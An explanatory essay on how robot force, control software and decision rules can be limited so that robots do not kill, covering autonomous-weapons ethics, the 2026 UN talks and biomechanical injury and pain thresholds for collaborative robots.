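# Limiting a robot's use of force so that it cannot kill, and what "doing harm" means for a machine

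## What would it mean to make a robot non-lethal by limiting its force?

A robot that works near people can hurt them, and limiting how hard it can push is one way to reduce the danger. Manufacturers traditionally kept industrial robots in cages. Over the past two decades, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli recount in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), they have also built collaborative robots, or cobots, which are arms meant to share a workspace with people and sometimes touch them. Limits on force, speed and energy now provide much of the protection that cages did. A more ambitious goal is a robot that does not kill, either because it cannot push hard enough or because something inside it restrains its force. Such a machine is usually called "non-lethal", which means that its designers have made death and permanent injury unlikely but not impossible.

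A one-armed household robot might receive an order to hand its owner a cup of water and, during a fire, another to hold the kitchen door shut.

A robot bringing its owner a cup may swing its arm too fast and hit them in the mouth, or close its gripper on a finger. In both cases the robot applies force to a body, and a low enough cap on that force, set using injury data, keeps the injury small. Now suppose the kitchen is filling with smoke and somebody is still inside. The robot leans on the door, the person cannot open it, and the smoke kills them. Because the robot never touches the person, a limiter that detects contact with people would never activate.

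Weaker motors would not be enough to make a robot non-lethal. In a kitchen fire, a robot too weak to hold the door shut against a frightened adult could still trap them by turning the key. An order to hold the door shut is not obviously wrong, however, because a shut door holds back smoke. If the kitchen is empty, leaning on the door may be the most useful thing the robot could do. Its posture and force would be the same whether or not anyone was inside, so the harm depends on whether the kitchen is occupied.

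"Force" has two meanings here. *Contact force* is the physical push between a robot and a body it touches, measured in newtons (one newton is about the weight of a small apple). *Use of force*, in law and ethics, is deliberate physical coercion of a person. A robot that accidentally bumps someone's elbow exerts contact force but doesn't coerce them. A robot that locks a person in a room uses force on them without touching them, and one that pins a person to the floor does both. Whether a use of force was justified depends on who was subjected to it, why, and how much was used, and a force sensor measures only part of how much was used.

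### Three things to forbid

A designer who wants a robot that does not kill could forbid it from exceeding a limit on some physical quantity, choosing an act that counts as killing, or causing an outcome that counts as harm. For now, harm means leaving somebody in worse bodily health than if the robot had done nothing. These prohibitions differ, and an act can easily break one without breaking the others.

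*Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples in which limiting a robot's force is not the same as preventing harm. A floor-cleaning robot in a grocery shop knocks away an old person's cane, and the fall may cause a serious injury even though the robot touched only the cane. A surgical robot cuts living tissue in an operation meant to help the patient. A general ban on damaging tissue, or a pressure limit strict enough to stop the robot from ever cutting anyone, would prevent the operation. The robot needs a rule that allows the planned incision but forbids nicking an artery, and those two cuts differ mainly in whether they serve the purpose of the operation.

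A rule against killing can also conflict with a rule to minimize harm. Hutler and colleagues build their account on the medical principle of nonmaleficence, "do no harm", which on their reading would not allow killing one person to save five. A robot told to keep total harm as low as possible would kill the one. Better sensors would not resolve this dispute, because it is about what to forbid.

Even an idle robot is an awkward standard for judging harm, because the result depends on when the robot is assumed to go idle. Hutler and colleagues imagine a surgical robot that fails to remove a sponge from the incision. They hold that the robot caused the resulting infection, because it had taken on the task. It left the patient worse off in that respect than a robot that never began the operation, but no worse off than one that froze just before the sponge was due to come out. Any formal definition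 of harm therefore has to specify the comparison.

### Where to put the prohibition: hardware

The simplest place to limit force is in the robot's body. Small motors, light links and rounded edges limit the harm the robot can do to a person, whatever its software commands. These limits require no information while the robot runs, but its designers have to guess beforehand who will stand near it, which parts of them it might hit and what it will be holding.

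Zanella and colleagues warn that people believe collaborative robots are safe by design, and then skimp on other protection. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes the safety standards for industrial robots, changed its wording in 2025 to discourage this belief. Under the revised standard, only an application can count as collaborative, not a robot. This seems right, because an arm with the same force limit is more dangerous carrying a knife than carrying a sponge.

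In *Runaround*, the science-fiction writer Asimov (1942) imagined a cruder built-in restriction. Two engineers stranded on Mercury find six old robots that cannot walk unless a human rides on their shoulders. One engineer thinks the makers added this feature to advertise safety. The restriction depends only on whether the robot has a rider, so it applies even when it puts people in danger. The engineers will die without selenium from the planet's sunlit side, where their suits protect them for about twenty minutes, but they cannot send the robots to fetch it alone.

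### Where to put the prohibition: the controller

A *controller* is the program that reads a machine's sensors and turns the readings into motor commands, many times a second. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the system at one instant. For an arm, these are the angle and speed of each joint, and perhaps the distance to the nearest person. An *objective* is something the controller should do as well as possible, such as reaching a cup quickly. The controller may give up some of one objective to get more of another. A *constraint* is a condition that must hold at all times, even if breaking it would greatly improve the robot's performance on its objectives.

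Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial for control engineers, write each constraint as a function of the state x that must never go negative:

φ(x) ≥ 0

If two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, φ is the distance between them minus 30. If an arm must not exceed a certain speed, φ is the permitted speed minus the actual speed. The states in which every such φ is zero or greater make up the *constraint set*.

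A controller must do more than keep the robot inside the constraint set at this instant, because the robot may already be unable to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but no driver could stop it in time. They therefore define a smaller *safe set*, from which the controller can keep all the constraints satisfied indefinitely. Similarly, a household robot's arm moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop if it can brake at a rate a. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 centimetres. If the constraint is to keep off the owner's face, an arm moving towards it at that speed from 5 centimetres away has not yet violated the constraint but cannot stop in time to avoid contact.

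A *safety filter* is a software layer that sits between the main controller and the motors and enforces the constraints. It takes in the command that the main controller wants, u_des, and sends out an actual command, u_act, chosen so as to

minimise ‖u_act − u_des‖, subject to the state staying in the safe set.

The safety device changes a command as little as possible and leaves safe commands alone. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through robots, divides the device into a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and an intervention that replaces the unsafe ones. The survey also summarizes the field's variants of this design.

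Hobbs and colleagues open with a case in which this kind of mechanism saved a life. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Engineers have continued to develop the approach, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a filter on a modified F-16 that enforced limits on g-force and altitude and kept the jet inside a set area.

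The 2016 system did not need to establish why the pilot had stopped flying. This indifference is the main attraction of a filter. It works in the same way whether the commands come from a human, a simple program or a neural network that nobody can fully check, so engineers can verify the filter and leave the rest unverified. (Hobbs and colleagues add that a filter should not replace all confidence in the main controller.)

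The guarantee is a theorem about a mathematical model, and Hobbs and colleagues say that it no longer holds when the real machine differs significantly from the model. A second limitation, which matters more for the door, is that a constraint can refer only to quantities in the state. The household robot's state holds joint angles, motor torques and possibly the distance to a visible person, so an engineer can write a constraint such as "do not press harder than this on a hand". The state has no entry for smoke in the lungs of somebody in the next room. An engineer could add one, but would then need a sensor and a predictive model to fill it in, which is much harder than limiting force. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending filters in roughly this direction, from the motion of machines to conversations between people and AI systems.

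### Where to put the prohibition: the decision rule

The remaining place for a limit is where the robot chooses what to do. A rule there blocks a plan, such as "hold the door shut", before any motor turns. The best-known rule of this kind is Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which one of the engineers in *Runaround* recites. It combines a ban, "a robot may not injure a human being", with a duty, "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". It takes priority over two further laws, on obeying orders and on self-preservation.

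The First Law's ban on injuring people and its duty to protect them require very different machines. A robot that obeys only the ban can always comply by switching itself off. The duty removes that option and, read literally, requires the robot to search for people to rescue. Hutler and colleagues object that the law blurs the distinction medical ethics draws between not harming people and giving them aid. In Asimov's later story "Little Lost Robot", engineers delete the duty because their robots keep rushing in to pull workers away from harmless doses of radiation. This creates a loophole, because a robot could drop a heavy weight over a man, knowing that it is able to catch it, and then decide not to.

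The First Law leaves almost all of its important words undefined. It uses "injure" in one clause and "harm" in the other, with no indication of whether they differ. It is also unclear whether a bruise, fright or a one-in-a-million chance of death counts. Zanella and colleagues raise the same questions about real robots, asking whether safety means no injury or also no pain, and whether a machine with a small chance of doing harm can count as safe. "Inaction" is even harder to define, because a robot is always failing to do countless things. Hutler and colleagues answer that designers must mark out a "sphere of responsibility". A care robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing a fall on the second floor, though it may be responsible for phoning for help. And if opening the kitchen door would save the person inside but let smoke reach a child in the hall, the robot breaks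 the First Law whether or not it opens the door.

In the story, Asimov's laws act as objectives that the robot trades off against each other, rather than as constraints. An order and a danger set up opposing "potentials" in the robot's brain, and the stronger one determines what it does. When they balance, the robot runs in circles round the selenium pool without fetching the selenium or coming home.

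*The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a software planner that follows constraints of the form "don't disturb C". These forbid any action that would make the condition C false, and they override human orders. For example, a program told to free up disk space must refuse if it can do so only by deleting files that have no backup. Any plan that reaches the goal without breaking a constraint is acceptable, whereas scoring every possible state of the world and looking for the plan with the best result can mean examining all the plans. But the proof that a plan is harmless rests on strong assumptions: the planner has complete and correct information about the starting situation, its actions have fully predictable effects, and nothing else, such as a fire, changes the world.

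A robot that follows a decision rule thus needs far more information than one with a force limit. According to Hutler and colleagues, it needs a catalogue of the ways people can be harmed, and it must recognise which people are present and what each is vulnerable to, because they consider an object dangerous only in relation to someone it could hurt. The robot described in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) also needs forecasts. When a person seems to be heading for a dangerous spot, a planner suggests points where the robot could intercept them, a simulator estimates how each attempt would turn out, and a supervising program ranks the options by Asimov's laws.

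Language models offer a way to avoid writing the catalogue by hand. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) ran more than 20 robots at a time in office buildings and collected about 77,000 trials over seven months. One model described the robot's camera image and listed five objects in the scene. Another proposed tasks, and a further check rejected unsuitable ones under a written "robot constitution". The constitution includes a version of the First Law without the inaction clause, along with rules that discourage tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment. Ahn and colleagues say that such models give no guarantee of safety even with good instructions, and they added conventional robot controls underneath. In the burning house, a robot built this way would have one layer that checks the wording of the task and another that restricts the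 motion of the arm, but neither would detect the person in the kitchen from a photograph of a closed door.

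## Who has proposed machines that may not kill, and why?

Asimov invented his ban on robots injuring people for a story. Since then, a philosopher, British research funders, a US Navy engineer and several humanitarian organisations have proposed rules for real machines, and these rules forbid quite different things.

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens has defended the broadest of these proposals. He argues that if people build autonomous robots at all, they should program them to be pacifists that never intentionally kill a human being or take part in a war. He thinks that people ought to be pacifists too, and that building a machine to kill violates that duty, but he also offers arguments meant for readers who reject pacifism. A weaker version of his rule would permit automated warfare if it were the most peaceful option available and its users had explored the alternatives. This exception is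 large, because a government going to war can usually claim to have met both conditions.

The principles for roboticists that British research councils sponsored in 2010 contain a narrower rule, that nobody should design a robot solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security. That exception covers most of the machines now being designed to kill. The rule also applies only to designers, and not to the robot's own decisions. A household robot that traps somebody in a burning kitchen doesn't break it, because nobody built the robot for that purpose.

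### Machines that target machines

The weapons engineer Canning proposed the most detailed rule in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, a slide presentation from the US Naval Surface Warfare Center. Under his rule, an armed robot acting on its own should attack the enemy's weapons and never the people using them. If commanders want to target a person, a human operator takes over by remote control. A setting he calls "Dial-a-Level" switches the robot between the two modes.

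Canning wanted to give robots more freedom to fire. Under the practice of the time, a human operator had to approve each release of a weapon, to avoid killing someone by accident. Every armed robot therefore needed an operator, which made large numbers of robots slow and expensive to run. He hoped that a robot that attacked only weapons could do without the operator and still overcome political and legal objections. The law did not require this restriction. Canning quotes a US Air Force lawyer who says that forces may often target either a gun or the person holding it, with no legal difference.

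In Canning's plan, the robot first warns an armed enemy that it is about to attack his weapon. It might then use a non-lethal device to drive him away before destroying the weapon. Canning openly acknowledges that an enemy who keeps using the weapon dies, and calls such deaths a "secondary consequence" of attacking it. He points to older systems that already work this way, such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun that automatically shoots at incoming missiles, and the CAPTOR mine, which listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at them.

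Canning's rule treats attacks on a missile and a submarine alike because both are aimed at machines, even though the missile has nobody aboard and a torpedo aimed at the submarine's hull may well kill its entire crew. The rule limits what the robot aims at but places very little limit on who dies. In his slides on protecting the robot, Canning loosens the rule further. Once somebody opens fire on the robot, he considers hostile intent established, and the robot may "kill the source". He does not explain what the robot should do when the source is a man with a rifle.

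Campaigners have proposed a limit similar to Canning's, though they started from the opposite position. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes autonomous weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that directly target humans, and restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Neither proposal would stop a soldier from killing someone with a remotely piloted drone. Like Canning's rule,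 both leave open how much physical force a machine may use.

### A robot has no life to defend

One argument for such bans starts from self-defence. A person may kill an attacker if nothing less will prevent their own death or serious injury, because the harm they avoid is comparable to the harm they cause. The destruction of a robot is only a loss of property. Shooting someone to save it would be like shooting a vandal to save a car, so danger to the robot cannot by itself justify killing.

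This argument seems right, and it is a good reason to delete Canning's clause about returning fire, at least where the fire comes from a person and only the robot is in danger. But it doesn't show that robots may never kill. People may also kill to defend others, and a robot can protect a crowd from an attacker as well as a police officer can. Sometimes protecting the robot also protects people. If a missile destroys the gun that guards a ship, the next missile may kill the crew. The laws of war also let a soldier shoot an enemy combatant who poses no immediate danger, unless he has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. That permission isn't based on self-defence, so the argument doesn't affect it.

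Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who develops autonomous weapons and argues in their favour, uses the same premise to defend lethal robots. Sparrow (2016) sets out Arkin's reasoning in *Robots and respect*. A frightened soldier may fire at a shape in a doorway because waiting could get him killed. Designers can make a robot hold its fire until it has identified the target with more confidence, even if waiting puts it at risk. Arkin adds that robots will have better sensors, will feel no fear or anger, need not share human cognitive biases, and will combine information from many sources faster. He therefore expects lethal robots to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, with the help of an "ethical governor", software meant to block unlawful attacks. Sparrow is persuaded by Arkin's claim that soldiers set a low standard, which Arkin bases on the attitudes and behaviour of American troops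 in Iraq.

Arkin could accept the whole self-defence argument and change very little in his proposal. His robot would never fire to save itself, but would still fire at enemy combatants once it had identified them.

### Is a ban easier to apply than the law of war?

A robot that obeys the law of war has to tell combatants from civilians, avoid civilian deaths that are disproportionate to the military gain, and spare anyone who has surrendered or is out of the fight. Sparrow points out that the robot must tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, in poor light, while moving. Recognising the rifle is not enough, because in many places where wars are fought men carry weapons as a matter of honour. A wounded, unconscious soldier may look the same to its sensors as one lying in ambush. To judge whether an attack is proportionate, the robot would need to know what the target is worth,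 what other ways there are to attack it, and whether the chance will come again. Sparrow doubts that any computer could do this without human-level general intelligence.

A robot that may not attack people avoids most of this problem. It does not need to know whether a person is a fighter, a farmer or a wounded man, because it may not shoot any of them, and nobody dies if it misclassifies someone. This is a strong argument for the ban in fighting in towns and against insurgents, where Sparrow expects lethal robots to fail for the foreseeable future.

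Only a rule against aiming at people has this simplicity in full. Canning's rule keeps much less of it, because his robot still has to recognise weapons and may attack only those that count as military objectives, so it must apply the law of war to objects. Sparrow mentions retired tanks that stand in playgrounds for children to climb on. A robot that attacks tanks and ignores people would be very dangerous there. A ban on causing any death, whatever the robot had aimed at, would be even harder to follow, since the robot would have to predict who might be inside or near its target.

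In some places the law of war is fairly easy to apply. There are few civilians under the sea, and tanks, warships and combat aircraft mostly have distinctive shapes and radar signatures. Sparrow concedes that an autonomous weapon confined to such targets, inside a marked-out area, might distinguish lawful ones more reliably than a human does. He rejects the claim that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate by nature. Recognising surrender or helplessness remains hard. A warship holed below the waterline, with its whole crew working to keep it afloat, is no threat, but it may look on radar like one that is ready to fight.

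Arkin also argues that his robots need only be better than soldiers, not perfect. Sparrow objects that this is the wrong standard for protecting innocent people. Somebody who deliberately or negligently killed two civilians for every ten combatants could not excuse himself by noting that other soldiers kill three. We require soldiers to obey the rules that protect civilians perfectly, even though they seldom do, and Sparrow thinks we may not send a machine that we expect to break them. This is convincing as an account of what would excuse a soldier, but less so as advice to a commander who has to send either soldiers or robots and knows that one choice will leave more civilians dead. Sparrow accepts that Arkin's argument succeeds if the number of dead civilians is all that matters.

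Some defenders of drones try to avoid this dispute by appealing to consent. They cite a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on militants to operations by the Pakistani army, because the army was much more destructive. Sparrow answers that such consent is close to coerced, because the villagers may have done nothing to bring the war on themselves and can choose only between two ways of being put at risk. Their preference is still evidence about which way is less dangerous, but defenders who use it as such are again arguing about the number of deaths.

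### Should a machine decide who dies?

Many people feel it is wrong for a machine to kill a person, even if it picks its targets flawlessly. But Skerker, Purves and Jenkins note in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain what difference it makes to a combatant whether a machine or another combatant kills him.

Sparrow's explanation draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. Anything we intentionally do to someone should express an attitude towards him that he can recognise as directed at him. By checking whether a man is a civilian, a soldier acknowledges that the man might have a right not to be attacked. When a robot selects and kills the man by itself, nobody has related to him in this way, and in a sense nobody decided that he should die.

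The obvious reply is that the officer who launched the robot made the decision. Sparrow takes this seriously. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away rarely knows who is there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If respect is possible in those cases, it is hard to see why it would be impossible when the weapon chooses between targets. The reply is also awkward for advocates of autonomous weapons, because the more they praise the machine's ability to make complex decisions, the less it looks like a mere tool of the officer. But Sparrow expects that at least some of these weapons will have no agency, and the strongest form of the argument fails for them.

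Sparrow then appeals to convention. Armies are allowed to kill a soldier in ways that leave him burned and bleeding, but mutilating his corpse is a war crime, even though the dead man feels nothing. The act is wrong because of what it expresses, and societies partly determine for themselves which acts express contempt. Sparrow cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to robots that are allowed to kill, and he interprets this as a widespread belief that sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin. He thinks this belief justifies a treaty ban. He admits that this makes the case much weaker than critics would like, and that it would no longer hold if people got used to the weapons, as they did with artillery and submarines.

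This is the hardest argument for a ban for Arkin to answer, because it doesn't depend on error rates, so a robot that makes fewer mistakes doesn't resolve it. But if Arkin is right that robots would kill fewer civilians, then a ban adopted out of respect for enemy soldiers would lead to more civilian deaths. The argument also applies to machines that target only vessels or equipment. The sailors in Canning's submarine die because a machine selected their vessel, and it is hard to believe that aiming at the hull shows them any more respect.

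### When refusing to kill costs lives

Suppose a man starts shooting patients in a hospital, and a delivery robot in the corridor is heavy enough to kill him by driving into him. A pacifist robot will not do this, so more patients die. Most people think a guard may kill the man to save the patients. It seems perverse to design a machine that could do the same and forbid it from doing so, especially out of respect for human life.

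The medical rule against killing one person to save five does little to defend the ban, since the rule is most plausible when the one is innocent. A better defense begins with how much the ban leaves the robot free to do. It can still lock a door, block the corridor, grab the rifle or call the police. Because it has no life to lose, it can also put itself in the line of fire, where a human guard might reasonably refuse to go. The ban applies only to the machine, so a person may still shoot.

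There will still be cases in which only killing would work and only the robot is close enough. The best reply is that designers have to choose one rule for every situation the robot will meet, including those in which it is mistaken. Suppose security robots meet 10,000 tense situations, and in one of them somebody is about to commit murder. If the robots are allowed to kill, and mistake a harmless person for a murderer in one situation out of a thousand, they will kill about ten innocent people for each murderer they stop. Canning also worries that an enemy could trick armed robots into killing when they should not, and he wants the robots to record their sensor data as evidence of the trick.

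This is a good reply, but it depends on how often the robots make mistakes. If mistakes fell to one in a million, the robots would kill one innocent person for every hundred murderers they stopped, and the ban would lead to far more deaths than it prevented. So the reply supports a ban only for as long as machines often misread people. Anyone who wants a permanent ban has to argue that it would be wrong to save the hospital patients even with a reliable machine, and respect for the gunman is a weak reason for that.

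### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews reports that a group of governmental experts instead has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

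Many states wanted more, and in October 163 of them had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Russia's reasons resemble Arkin's. In an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and claims that such weapons can reduce harm. At the same meeting, Austria warned that another mandate only to discuss the issue would not resolve the remaining disputes.

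The conference could build on a report that the experts had adopted by consensus overnight on 4–5 September, after three years of work on successive drafts. The December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), shows what kinds of limit they were considering. It would prohibit the use of systems that cannot comply with the law of war, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires. It also calls for states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through measures such as limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks that a system may carry out on its own.

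The draft covers more than human control, but it sets no cap on the force of an attack. Its closest provision repeats the old rule against weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. That rule has no threshold in newtons or joules, and it allows lethal weapons.

One recommended measure is for states to restrict the use of these systems to "military objects". Read literally, this would exclude people, much like Canning's rule, but other parts of the draft make that reading doubtful. The draft specifically forbids attacks on civilians, which would be unnecessary if it already excluded all attacks on people, and the measure's stated purpose is to protect civilians and their property. A state that wanted to aim autonomous weapons at enemy soldiers could argue that the draft does not clearly forbid it.

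The word "lethal" does little to narrow the draft. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair had removed a passage defining the word. A weapon that can be used merely to injure people or destroy objects still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. In an automatic United Nations transcript from the last evening of the September talks, the chair explains that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Canning's robot would probably qualify, even with strict orders to attack only empty vehicles.

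The September report was weaker than some earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the report affirms the need for human control and judgement and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law of war, but that states including Russia and the United States had other provisions weakened. The report no longer refers to design, development, ethics, predictability or reliability. The chair also dropped a paragraph on manufacturing, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Neither he nor Human Rights Watch mentions a limit on force.

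Even the agreed wording on control may require little. Before the group adopted the report, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that, in the country's view, the wording creates no new legal standard and does not demand constant human control. The delegate added that a paragraph on mission limits allows autonomous functions that a human has authorised in advance, including "self-protection". If that covers shooting at people, a robot could kill to save itself, even though self-defence is the justification for killing that a robot has least claim to.

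## How much force injures or kills a person?

An engineer who wants to cap a robot's contact force needs a figure in newtons, which the UN talks did not produce. Much of the evidence comes from car-crash research, in which engineers have worked for decades to find how hard a blow must be to break a bone or injure a brain. Car crashes are a poor guide to robot injuries because robots move more slowly but can also pin a person against a wall and keep pushing. As before, harm means that a person's bodily health is worse than if the robot had done nothing.

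### Grading and predicting injuries

Doctors and crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which has seven levels, from 0 (no injury) to 6 (fatal). Level 1 is minor and level 3 is serious. The scale describes injuries that have already happened. To predict injuries, engineers hit a crash-test dummy and compute a *severity index* from its sensors. Each index covers one part of the body. Head indices mostly use acceleration, while neck indices use forces and torques. Researchers have also estimated how likely an injury at each AIS level is for a given index score.

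Roboticists borrowed the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which is the largest value of

(t₂ − t₁) × ā^2.5

Here ā is the head's average acceleration between the times t₁ and t₂ (in seconds), measured in multiples of g, the acceleration of a falling object. Engineers check every interval up to a maximum length, often 36 milliseconds, and keep the highest result. If a blow accelerates the head at an average of 20 g for 10 milliseconds, the score for that interval is about 18. At 40 g for the same time, the score is about 101, because doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by nearly six.

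The exponent also magnifies mistakes in the acceleration. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) reports that the two groups who first applied the HIC to robots entered acceleration in metres per second squared instead of g. That mistake makes a score about 300 times too high.

### Robot arms and crash-test dummies

Haddadin and his colleagues at the German Aerospace Center used the German Automobile Club's crash-test centre to drive a robot arm into a dummy at speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second. The arm weighed 14 kg, but its *effective mass*, the mass acting at the point and in the direction of contact, was only about 4 kg because much of an arm barely moves when its tip swings. Every injury index for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the band that Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, colours green.

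The researchers then let the arm hit a volunteer at up to 2.7 metres per second in the chest, abdomen and shoulder, and up to 1.5 metres per second in the head. They had programmed it to keep moving after a collision. The volunteer was unhurt. A test on one person who expected the blow is weak evidence about other people, but the result is consistent with the dummy's readings.

To test whether a heavier robot is much more dangerous, the team repeated the head impacts with industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg, using a mock-up of the dummy's head. At speeds up to 2 metres per second, the estimated chance of a serious head injury never rose above about 0.15%. At 3.7 metres per second, the largest robot's HIC score was 246, which corresponds to about a 3.6% chance of such an injury. Its score at a given speed was not much higher than that of the 235 kg robot.

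Haddadin and colleagues explain this with a comparison. Being hit in the head by an enormous robot at 2 metres per second is nearly the same as running into a wall at that speed, which hurts but rarely kills. In their simplified model, a robot of effective mass m_R that hits a head of mass m_H produces this fraction of the peak force that an infinitely heavy robot would produce at the same speed:

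√( m_R / (m_R + m_H) )

An effective mass of 17 kg gives 90% of the maximum, which implies a head mass of about 4 kg. The same formula gives about 71% for the light arm, whose effective mass is 4 kg. Making a robot ten times heavier than the light arm adds fairly little to the blow, as long as the head is free to move away.

But a low HIC score doesn't mean that an impact is harmless. Car-crash tests usually start at about 10 metres per second, and researchers designed the HIC to separate life-threatening head injuries from survivable ones at such speeds. Using it on a robot is a bit like weighing a letter on bathroom scales. (Haddadin and colleagues think it may become useful for robots that play football against people, since those would have to move much faster.)

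The HIC also depends only on the head's acceleration, while bones break from the force at the point of contact. In the robot tests, that force reached thousands of newtons. Haddadin and colleagues estimate that a heavy robot moving at only 0.5 to 1 metre per second could break most of the bones in the face. The forehead is tougher and should withstand an impact at about 2 metres per second. At that speed, even a light arm could break the upper jaw.

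These estimates are deliberately pessimistic because they assume the stiffest bone the researchers found in the literature. Their model predicts a broken forehead from an impact of 10 joules. In tests that dropped the heads of dead bodies onto the ground, fractures were unusual below 50 joules, although other researchers have found them at 37. Haddadin and colleagues think their limits err on the safe side by about a factor of two. An engineer could reasonably use the limits to set a cautious speed, but not to predict what would happen to a particular person.

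A robot that reacts only after it detects a collision can't prevent this kind of injury. The force of a blow to the head peaks and fades within 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the torque in the arm's joints starts to rise. Haddadin and colleagues also tried triggering the reaction from a sensor at the point of impact, which detected contact almost at once. The injury scores stayed the same, because the motors could not slow the arm fast enough. If the household robot swings a cup into its owner's mouth, it has done most of the damage by the time it can stop. The designer has to limit the arm's speed beforehand or add padding to reduce the impact.

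### When the person can't move away

In all of these impacts the head could recoil. If it is against a wall, the robot keeps pushing until something stops it, and the robot's mass matters a great deal. Haddadin and colleagues simulated robots hitting a trapped head at 2 metres per second, each braking as hard as it could after contact. They calculated the following forces, in thousands of newtons:

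| Weight of robot | Force on trapped upper jaw | Force on trapped forehead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | 1.2 (fracture) | 3.5 (no fracture) |
| 54 kg | 2.2 (fracture) | 6.9 (fracture) |
| 235 kg | 5.1 (fracture) | 16.3 (fracture) |
| 2,350 kg | 23.6 (fracture) | 86.3 (fracture) |

The model is valid only until the bone breaks, so a real skull would not experience the largest forces calculated. Once the bone breaks, the head offers much less resistance, and the robot may go on to cause a worse injury. Haddadin and colleagues conclude that a heavy robot could kill a person by clamping either the head or the chest. The 14 kg arm caused none of the injuries they examined at speeds up to 1 metre per second.

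Even that arm can be dangerous at a much lower speed if it is almost straight. Suppose its elbow is bent and somebody's head is trapped in front of its hand. As the elbow straightens, the hand pushes forward with a force roughly equal to the motor's torque divided by the sideways distance between the elbow and the line of the push. This distance shrinks towards zero, so the possible force grows without limit. People use the same effect when they brace a nearly straight leg to shift a heavy wardrobe. Engineers call the fully straight position a *singularity*.

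The upper jaw breaks at about 660 newtons. According to Haddadin and colleagues, a rigid version of the arm with no collision detection could reach that force starting about 27 cm before the straight position. The head hardly accelerates while this happens, so its HIC score would be close to zero.

A collision detector works well here because the force builds slowly enough for the robot to react. When the researchers set theirs to trigger at 10% of the maximum joint torque, the dangerous zone shrank to about 2 cm. With a 2% threshold, the force stayed below 660 newtons throughout a full simulation of the arm. The detector can therefore prevent a light arm from crushing a person's head, although it is useless against a fast blow. The designer still has to ensure that the detector works and that the arm backs away instead of locking in place.

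### Why the limits use pain

Researchers cannot ethically press on volunteers until a bone breaks, so data on fractures come from dead bodies, dummies and reconstructed accidents. Zanella and colleagues point out that researchers can learn little from such data about where mild injury begins in a living person. Pain is easier to study, because people can report when it starts and end the test. It also normally starts before the body is damaged, so a robot that never presses hard enough to cause pain should never press hard enough to injure. The international limits on contact force for collaborative robots are based on this reasoning.

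Many of the numbers behind those limits come from a German experiment. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66 at 29 places on the body. A machine pressed a blunt, square probe with a contact surface of about 1.9 square centimetres against the skin. The force rose by 5 newtons per second at most sites, and by 2 newtons per second at the temple, the jaw muscle and the neck muscle. The volunteers pushed a button when the pressure became just noticeably painful, and the probe withdrew.

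The median force at which pain began was 15 newtons on the jaw muscle, about the weight of a 1.5 kg bag of flour, and 58 newtons on the tip of the index finger. For the middle 80% of the volunteers, the threshold ranged from 9 to 26 newtons at the jaw and from 35 to 102 at the fingertip. A robot that pressed on the jaw with the median force would hurt about half of them.

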